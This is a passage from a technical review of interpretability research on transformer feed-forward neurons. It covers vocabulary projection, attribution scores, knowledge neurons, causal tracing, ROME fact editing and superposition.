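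One annotated vector from layer 6 of the Wikipedia model illustrates the judgements involved. The student assigned 24 of its 30 tokens to positions and directions ("front", "rear", "north"), and grouped three more ("Name", "surname", "name") as a second pattern, although the instructions required four. The student left out "hind", perhaps because its dictionary note described a spotted fish. Geva and colleagues believe that their figures understate how often value vectors encode a concept, because annotators saw the tokens without context.

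GPT-2 normalises the stream before it computes logits, while the projection skips this step. When Geva and colleagues normalised each value vector before projecting it, the top 30 tokens overlapped with the original top 30 by 64.5% on average (tokens in both lists as a share of tokens in either). The overlap between a value vector's list and a random vector's was close to zero.

### Raising some tokens or lowering others

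Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that feed-forward layers mostly promote new candidate tokens and seldom push the current top token down. In 2020 they had guessed that the layers often veto the top token. For the 2022 experiments, they ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 texts and took the ten largest updates in each layer, measured by activation size times the length of the value vector. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good, these ten neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the most favourable one added 8.5. When a layer pushed the top token out of first place, the average change to that token's logit was only 0.1, with extremes of 4.0 and −3.6.

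Raw logits can't fully show whether a neuron promotes or vetoes tokens. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to every token except A, while another subtracts 2 from A and leaves the others alone. The first seems to promote the other tokens and the second to veto A, but both change the probabilities in exactly the same way. The ten neurons also account for only about 5% of the summed size of a typical layer's updates. Still, in the last few layers of both models, the largest updates push the top token down strongly.

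Setting activations by hand gives more direct evidence that the projections are informative. Geva and colleagues searched the lists for ten value vectors with words such as "safe" and "thank", which took one person under five minutes. They then fixed the activations of these vectors at 3 and let GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Banning a list of words reduced the share to 46.9%, and using ten vectors drawn at random from those automatically rated as harmless reduced it only to 52.7%. The effect therefore depended on what the chosen vectors promoted.

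### Why early layers are harder to read

Geva and colleagues found patterns among the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors at every depth, covering 20% to 65% of those tokens depending on the layer. In the 2020 study, value vectors in the lower layers almost never ranked the next token first. Both results can be true, because a value vector's top tokens may be drinks even when the next word in the text is not a drink.

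Direct projection, which multiplies an early neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix, ignores the vector's effect on the outputs of later layers. An attention head in a later layer, for example, turns $v$ into $W_O W_V v$, up to normalisation and the attention weight. Suppose the residual stream has width two, $v = (1, 0)$, the unembedding vector of "basketball" is $(0, 1)$, and the head turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 4)$. Direct projection gives "basketball" a score of 0, while the head's output gives it 4. Yu and Ananiadou report that most of the influential early neurons they found become readable only after attention heads have transformed their outputs. Near the end of the model, fewer components remain to transform a neuron's output, so direct projection captures more of its effect.

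### A score for one neuron on one text

Geva and colleagues treat a neuron as raising a token's probability whenever it adds a positive amount to that token's logit. The four-token example from Yu and Ananiadou, with starting logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, shows that this is not always so. The last column below gives the change in the natural logarithm of the first token's probability, which starts at 0.03:

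| Amounts added to the four logits | Probability of first token | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.01 | −1.63 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.00 | −3.97 |

In the first row, the token's logit rises by 1 but its probability falls, because the fourth token's logit rises more. The last two rows show the same value vector with activations of opposite sign. An informal forum post, *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, reports that a single neuron can often account for the token a newer model generates, but it relies on logits, so the same caution applies.

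Yu and Ananiadou therefore score a neuron by the change in log probability. For a feed-forward neuron $n$ and a token $w$, the score is

$$S_n(w) = \log p(w \mid x + a_n v_n) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability one gets by applying the unembedding matrix and the softmax to $x$ directly. For an attention neuron, $x$ is the stream that enters the attention layer. Writing out the softmax gives

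$$S_n(w) = a_n\,(e_w \cdot v_n) - \log \sum_{u} p(u \mid x)\, \exp\big(a_n\, e_u \cdot v_n\big).$$

The first term is how much the neuron adds to the logit of $w$. The second is a kind of average of what it adds to all tokens, with more weight on the tokens that the stream already makes likely. The neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 scores 3 − 1.19 = 1.81, and the one that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 scores the same, 6 − 4.19 = 1.81. A neuron can score differently on two texts even with the same activation, because $x$ differs.

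A neuron can get a high score without separating the answer from similar tokens. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large has "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland" among its top tokens. If the answer is "Finland", this neuron gets a high score for raising "Finland" above the rest of the vocabulary, though it may do little to separate "Finland" from "Ireland".

### The comparison with seven other scores

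Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven others on GPT-2 large (36 layers) and Llama-7B (32 layers). They used TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept a question only if the model ranked the correct token among its top ten and above all other words of the same type. This left 1,350 for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

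For each text, they used each score to select ten feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero and ran the model again. A better score should select neurons whose removal makes the model worse at predicting the correct token. The table shows the averages. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the model ranks the correct token first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Score used to select the ten neurons | GPT-2 large: reciprocal rank | Probability (%) | Log probability | Llama-7B: reciprocal rank | Probability (%) | Log probability |
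|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.361 | 7.1 | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5 | −2.24 |
| Increase in log probability | 0.201 | 3.4 | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2 | −3.91 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 0.214 | 3.6 | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8 | −3.35 |
| Increase in probability | 0.219 | 3.7 | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0 | −3.57 |
| Length of value vector | 0.363 | 7.1 | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3 | −2.25 |
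| Size of activation | 0.439 | 8.6 | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9 | −2.35 |
| 1 / rank of the token in the projection | 0.306 | 5.8 | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1 | −2.49 |
| Activation × length of value vector | 0.394 | 8.1 | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6 | −2.39 |
| Activation / rank of the token | 0.232 | 4.0 | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0 | −3.06 |

The log-probability score does best on every measure, but its lead over the next two scores is small, especially in GPT-2, and Yu and Ananiadou give no confidence intervals. Scoring neurons by the length of their value vectors is almost a control, because the length doesn't depend on the text and the score selects the same ten neurons every time. Removing those neurons has almost no effect.

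Removing the neurons with the largest activations raises the average probability of the correct answer in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing tokens. In Llama-7B, though, the reciprocal rank and the log probability get slightly worse. These averages can move in opposite directions if the correct answer becomes much less likely on a few texts. For example, if the probabilities on two texts change from 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.35 and 0.07, their mean rises, but the mean of their logarithms falls from −1.61 to −1.85.

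Activation becomes useful when combined with the projection. Dividing the activation by the token's rank achieves 84% of the log-probability score's reduction in GPT-2, but only 69% in Llama-7B. The sign of the activation may explain some of this gap. Llama-7B's gated neurons can have large negative activations, and when the activation is negative, a neuron that ranks the answer first pushes it down. The simpler score ignores the sign, so it would count such a neuron as helpful.

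Yu and Ananiadou also applied their score to whole layers. For every type of answer, the ten highest-scoring layers lie between layers 19 and 33 in GPT-2 large and between layers 16 and 31 in Llama-7B, counting from zero. Attention layer 23 of Llama-7B scores highest for languages, capitals and countries, while the four highest-scoring layers for numbers are all feed-forward layers. When they removed the top 1% of attention heads for one type of answer, the probability of such answers fell by 53.3% in GPT-2 and 48.2% in Llama-7B. The probability of answers of unrelated types fell by less than 10%.

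### Why log probability selects earlier layers

In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by the increase in probability selects them almost only from layers 23 to 31, while scoring by the increase in log probability also selects neurons from layer 17 onwards. They differ because the same change in log probability produces a much larger change in probability when the token is already likely. A neuron with a log probability score of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7, which adds 0.00017 to a probability of 0.0001 but 0.17 to a probability of 0.1. The answer is usually still unlikely in the middle layers, so neurons there rarely raise its probability enough to be selected.

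To see this in the models, Yu and Ananiadou drew a straight line from the stream at the start of the model to the stream at the end, and computed the answer's probability at 61 evenly spaced points along it. On average, log probability rose roughly linearly over the first two-thirds of the line and then more slowly, while probability rose mostly in the last third. The points are blends of the first and last states, not actual layers, so they illustrate the shape of the two measures more than the model's own progress.

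The slower rise at the end suggests that the log-probability score has the opposite bias. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token at 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 in log probability. A neuron in the last layer that makes a likely answer certain therefore gets a low score. Yu and Ananiadou note that their score still selects neurons from the last layers, but suggest that a better method should give those layers more credit. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which layers seem to write the answer.

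### What the score takes for granted

Yu and Ananiadou start by considering how the final stream would change without one neuron's output, but the score they adopt treats the stream at the neuron's own layer as if it were the final one. It therefore measures a change in a prediction that the model never makes, and later layers may strengthen or cancel that change. Their formula also leaves out the final normalisation. If normalising halved all the logits in the four-token example, the neuron with a score of 1.81 would score 0.84. The scaling factor varies between layers, so leaving it out can change how neurons from different layers rank.

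The removal experiment checks this assumption indirectly. When Yu and Ananiadou zero the selected neurons and run the model again, the change affects all later layers, and the answer's probability still drops sharply. The score is therefore good enough to identify influential neurons, even if its individual values are inexact.

A further assumption is that the scores roughly add up. Across layers they add up exactly, because each layer starts from the stream the previous one left and the intermediate terms cancel. Within a layer, Yu and Ananiadou add each neuron's output separately to the same starting stream, so the sum is only approximate. Separate scores overcount when neurons raise the same tokens. For example, two neurons that each add 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits score 1.81 each, or 3.63 in total, but adding both outputs at once gives a score of only 3.00.

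Yu and Ananiadou report enough figures to check this for the feed-forward layers of Llama-7B:

| | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of layer scores | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |
| Sum of all neuron scores | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Sum of positive neuron scores | 77.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Sum of the 100 highest scores | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

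The first two rows differ by 8% to 44%, which is tolerable for a rough account. The third row, for languages, is more troubling because the positive scores add up to 77.4 and the negative ones to about −75, so they nearly cancel and leave a total of only 2.5. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the top 100 neurons have about the same total as all neurons together. But those 100 neurons supply only 8% of the positive scores for languages, so the similar totals don't mean that the other neurons contribute nothing.

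The top neurons are nonetheless necessary. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each text, the probability of the answer fell by more than 99% in both models. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by about 0.1%.

Setting a neuron to zero is a debatable way to remove it. If a neuron has an activation of about 2 on most texts and 2.1 on this one, zeroing removes 2.1, although only 0.1 is specific to this text. Replacing the activation with its average across texts (mean ablation) would remove only the 0.1. Zeroing a neuron's weights also switches it off at every position in the text, whereas the score for a feed-forward neuron covers only the last position.

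Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, got a rather different result with most of the same scores on GPT-2 large. They zeroed ten neurons at a time and measured how well the model predicted the last token of hateful Wikipedia comments. Removing the neurons with the largest activations cut that token's average probability to 0.007, compared with 0.100 for the neurons chosen by their version of the log-probability score. The order reverses for average log probability, which was −5.2 for the activations and −10.9 for the log-probability score. They tested only ten comments, so a single one on which the prediction hardly changed could explain the reversal. The comments were also easy for the model, which still gave the last token a probability of 0.987 after losing the neurons with the longest value vectors. The intact model in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment averaged only 0.071. This is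 weak evidence, but it suggests that removing strongly active neurons does not help the answer on every kind of text.

### Cost, and the comparison with gradients

Yu and Ananiadou chose this kind of score mainly because they thought the alternatives required too much computation. Llama-7B has 11,008 feed-forward neurons and 4,096 attention neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 483,328 in total. Measuring each neuron's effect by removing it would take that many runs of the model for every text, whereas the log-probability score needs only one.

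However, the score requires projecting every value vector onto the vocabulary. With about 30,000 tokens and a stream of width 4,096, doing this for all the feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B takes about 43 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as running the model on 6,000 tokens. The projections don't depend on the text, so one can compute them once and store them, but the table has over ten billion entries.

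Gradient methods are not as expensive as the argument implies. A backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the derivative of the model's output with respect to every neuron's activation at once. Integrated gradients, which other researchers used to find "knowledge neurons", averages such derivatives along a path. If $a_n'$ is a baseline activation and $M$ the output of interest, the score is

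$$\mathrm{IG}_n = (a_n - a_n') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}\bigg|_{a_n' + t(a_n - a_n')} dt.$$

With a single step, the method reduces to multiplying the change in activation by one derivative, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains.

Yu and Ananiadou's score is a special case of this formula, where $M$ is the log probability read from the stream at the neuron's own layer and the activation rises from 0 to $a_n$ with the layer's other neurons at zero. The integral is then the difference in $M$ between the endpoints, which is exactly $S_n(w)$. If $M$ is instead the model's real output, the integral also includes the neuron's indirect effects through later layers. Measuring those effects requires the extra backward passes.

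Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they did not compare their score with gradient methods or with causal tests of individual neurons. Later studies of newer models have tended to favour gradient methods. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of Google's Gemma 2, used a variant of integrated gradients because it located knowledge neurons more precisely than other published methods.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients with a method called RelP on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP runs the model normally but computes derivatives as if the attention weights, the normalising denominators and the sigmoid factor inside Swish were constants. Where two varying quantities multiply, as in a gated neuron, it halves the derivative to avoid counting the same contribution twice. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for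 integrated gradients in the paper's set-up.

RelP and integrated gradients were both tested on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Each method ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 new pairs, only the highest-ranked neurons were left unchanged, and all the others were set to their average activations. With RelP, keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve almost all of the difference between the two verbs' logits. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the text as two neurons. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result.

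Arora and colleagues use a grammatical task and leave the log-probability score out of their main experiments, so their results don't show which method would be best at finding the neurons behind factual answers. They also measure success by the difference between two logits. A neuron that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally has no direct effect on that difference, but it can have a high log-probability score for either verb.

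## Whether feed-forward neurons store facts

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, fills in blanks in text. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", it answers "Dublin". A researcher who links a feed-forward neuron to this fact may mean that the neuron responds to a pattern in the text, that its output helps the model express the fact, or that the neuron stores the fact. These claims need different evidence:

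| Claim about a neuron | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It responds to a pattern | Its activation is higher on texts with the pattern than on similar texts without it |
| It helps express the fact | Changing its activation changes the probability of "Dublin" more than changing other active neurons does |
| It stores the fact | Changing its weights changes the fact in every wording, along with whatever follows from it, and leaves other facts alone; the answer does not reach the neuron ready-made from elsewhere |

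Removing the value neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found makes the answer far less likely, so these neurons help express facts. But they could be amplifying an answer that earlier layers have worked out. Much of the dispute is over how much of the last row to require before saying that neurons store a fact.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. They scored each neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the correct answer, using a baseline activation of zero and approximating the integral in 20 steps. If $P(z)$ is that probability when the neuron's activation at the blank is set to $z$, and $a_n$ is its original activation, the exact score is $P(a_n) - P(0)$. This is how much the probability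 would fall if only this neuron were set to zero. For example, if zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.52, its exact score is 0.08.

A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues filtered the neurons using about nine paraphrases of each fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this test on more than a set share of the fact's prompts. The share started at 70%, and they adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, which is small because the procedure set that range.

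The experiments covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth". Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation instead, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. The drop from zeroing is expected because the score measures almost the same thing. Doubling is a better test because the score doesn't depend on activations above their normal level. Both results are good evidence that the neurons help express the fact.

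The neurons also respond to a pattern, although it may be broader than one fact. The two neurons for Ireland and Dublin had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", and −0.30 on a text about enjoying Dublin, "Ireland's famed city". Dai and colleagues interpret this as a response to the fact itself, but a neuron that detects mentions of capitals would behave the same way. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, or about 30% of each fact's set, while facts with different relations share 0.09. Some of these neurons therefore seem to be associated with the relation more than with the individual fact.

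To test whether they could change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. However, many random neurons are probably almost inactive on the prompt, so editing their value vectors would barely affect the residual stream. Random neurons with activations similar to those of the chosen neurons would have been a fairer control. Without that control, the experiment shows that editing the chosen neurons can change BERT's answer, but not that those neurons stored the old one.

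### Tracing recall to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which layers recall a fact, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal states.
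2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

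Meng and colleagues then restored early states while holding that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but they kept it when the researchers held the attention outputs fixed instead. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

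Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. Besides studying a different kind of model, they examined neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so they could not have found recall at the subject's tokens.

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which writes a new fact into a single layer's $W_{\text{out}}$. ROME treats that matrix as an associative memory, so it makes no claim about individual neurons. They tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. After each edit, they checked whether GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects:

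| | False answer preferred, original wording | False answer preferred, paraphrases | True answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits to middle layers generalised best, peaking at layer 18. These results agreed with the traces, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored at those locations.

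### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", to look for the BERT neurons responsible for the choice of determiner.

The search identified the same layer 9 neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another neuron, in layer 10, for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Zeroing the layer 9 neuron made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "every". By the measures Dai and colleagues use, grammar was about as localised as facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

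Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. The edits also had little effect. On the determiner test used to find these neurons, BERT preferred the correct form in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it, and no other determiner test they report changed more. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which they say are not knowledge.

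If the search also finds a few influential neurons for a grammatical rule, finding such neurons for a fact cannot show that they are a special store of facts. But a model might well store facts and grammar in the same way, so this result doesn't rule out that the neurons store facts. The weak effects of the edits don't rule it out either, because other neurons may hold the same information.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, its completions recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Nearly all the edits worked in the original wording, but about half carried over to a synonym and about a quarter to the reversed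 sentence.

Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem with reversed sentences. They hold that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. On this view, the reversal test shows that each stored association works in only one direction. This is compatible with the model storing facts, but not with what philosophers usually mean by knowledge.

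The failure with synonyms is harder to interpret. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different activations at the subject's last token, and ROME changes the output for only one of them. The original model answered correctly for both, so training had somehow covered cases that the edit missed. The edit's narrowness may therefore be due more to ROME than to how the model stored the original fact.

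### Where tracing points and where editing works

If facts are stored where causal tracing locates them, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and applied ROME at each one. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

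At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Predictor of edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

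This comparison is limited because ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% may come from the poor results at the last layer.

Other experiments by Hase and colleagues partly answer this concern. They tried more editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, because the model had to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject.

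Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" can change the answer while layer 17 still raises the logit of "Seattle". They conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, so a successful edit does not confirm a claim about where a fact is stored. They still think that tracing shows which states carry factual information and that it revealed the importance of the subject's last token.

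This result is compatible with the agreement Meng and colleagues reported. They compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the layer that matters most for one fact is the best place to edit that fact. Niu and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion that better understanding may fail to help with editing. They think the problem is editing only the feed-forward layers.

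Average tracing and editing results may not agree in every model either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than the traces suggested.

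Tracing results can also depend on the phrasing of the fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. The paper gives only a few examples, and one of its prompts ("remains the most iconic structure in") is an indirect way to elicit the city. Researchers still use tracing to help choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, repeats the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, although it also compares editing results for eight candidate ranges.

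### Looking for more specific neurons

The paraphrase filter removes neurons that depend on one wording, but it keeps any neuron that matters for every fact. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) added a penalty for such neurons. They used a version of Llama-2-7B trained to follow instructions and made each question multiple-choice, so that the model could answer with a single letter even when the full answer was a sentence.

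They call the neurons they found "query-relevant", meaning relevant to the user's question. The term is unrelated to "query neuron", Yu and Ananiadou's name for an earlier neuron that helps activate a value neuron.

Chen and colleagues first compute integrated gradients for each neuron, using the linear term of the gated neuron, and combine the results from three prompt templates. The high-scoring neurons for one question form a cluster. They then multiply each neuron's score by

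$$\log \frac{|C|}{m_n + 1},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters and $m_n$ is the number that contain neuron $n$. With 552 clusters, a neuron in nine of them gets a factor of 4.0, and one in 275 gets 0.7. Finally, they discard "common neurons", those in more than 30% of clusters. Several of these promote punctuation, words such as "and", or the answer letters B and C.

To test the remaining neurons, about 13 to 15 per question, they doubled or zeroed them and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for questions from unrelated fields. The questions covered six school subjects, and facts expressed in six languages:

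| Method | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to Llama | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect unrelated questions as much as related ones. The full method is far more selective, but its comparison questions come from other fields, so a neuron that helps with biology in general would pass the test without storing any single biological fact. The 35% to 49% overlap between subjects also suggests that many of the neurons are not specific to one fact.

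*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) addresses a different weakness of ROME, whose edits depend heavily on the subject. If an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games to Los Angeles, the model may also name Los Angeles as the previous host. ROME's key for the fact is the activations at the subject's last token, averaged over random preceding texts, so it does not distinguish the next host from the previous one.

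The paper's method, FiNE, chooses neurons by how much each adds directly to the answer's logit. This score has the limits already described for raw logits and direct projection. FiNE then trains a change to the chosen neurons' value vectors, leaving out the last few layers to protect the model's fluency.

In GPT-J, *Precise Localization of Memories* compares the methods on counterfactual edits. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, mostly for prompts that keep the subject and change the relation:

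| Method | Edit success | Locality, first measure | Locality, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons, original edit | 18.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| Knowledge neurons, FiNE's edit | 66.6% | 76.8% | 63.5% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% | 33.1% |
| FiNE | 99.8% | 84.2% | 54.2% |

The original knowledge-neuron edit preserves other answers largely because it changes so little. The second row is more informative because it applies FiNE's edit to neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' method. Its lower success rate suggests that the choice of neurons matters, although the two methods may also select different numbers of neurons. Even with FiNE, the edited model often fails to update other answers that should follow from the new one. On two of the three measures of this, FiNE scores 17.5% and 37.4%, compared with 14.8% and 18.6% for the unedited model. FiNE finds better places to write a new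 answer, but the evidence that neurons store facts has the same gap as before.

### Storage, access or routing

The storage view still has defenders. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the work on knowledge neurons and editing as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. It also cites studies in which the number of facts a model can store grows with its parameter count at a nearly optimal rate. Those capacity studies support the claim that facts are stored somewhere in the weights, but they don't show that particular neurons store a given fact.

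A neuron could also give access to facts without containing them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing across many prompts. Suppressing such an "entity cell" made the model fail on facts about that entity. The researchers also replaced the entity's name with a placeholder token and activated the cell there. This often let the model recall facts about the entity, usually with a single neuron, while activating the wrong cell did not. Since one neuron affects many facts about the same entity, it may identify the subject while later parts of the model supply the facts. The effect was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other models.

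*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that knowledge neurons route information rather than store facts. It applies Dai and colleagues' scoring to 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt were among the 27 that the paper had already identified as routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points, while removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4. The paper concludes that the facts arrive through attention and that the neurons push the prediction towards function words.

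That increase is puzzling because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability, apart from approximation error. The increase may come from zeroing 20 neurons together, or some of the 20 may have had negative scores. The sample is also small. BERT's knowledge neurons showed almost no overlap between relations, so these neurons may not be the same kind that Dai and colleagues found.

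## Whether single neurons are the right unit of explanation

Describing a model neuron by neuron works best if each neuron responds to one kind of thing, but many don't. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron is highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, and another on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a language model, high activation of a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of its meanings applies to the text. Editing its value vector to change one fact would also affect the model's output on unrelated texts that activate it.

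### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about boats, that corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

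$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $x$ is a vector of $n$ activations, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and the strengths $g_j$ are mostly zero on any one input.

Suppose two neurons represent three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$. The first neuron is active for features 1 and 3, so it is polysemantic. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Their inner products with the three directions are 1, 0 and 0.7, and the largest correctly picks out feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are $(1, 1)$ and the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the largest wrongly picks out feature 3. Representing more features than neurons therefore works only if few of them occur together. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, with room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles and interfere less.

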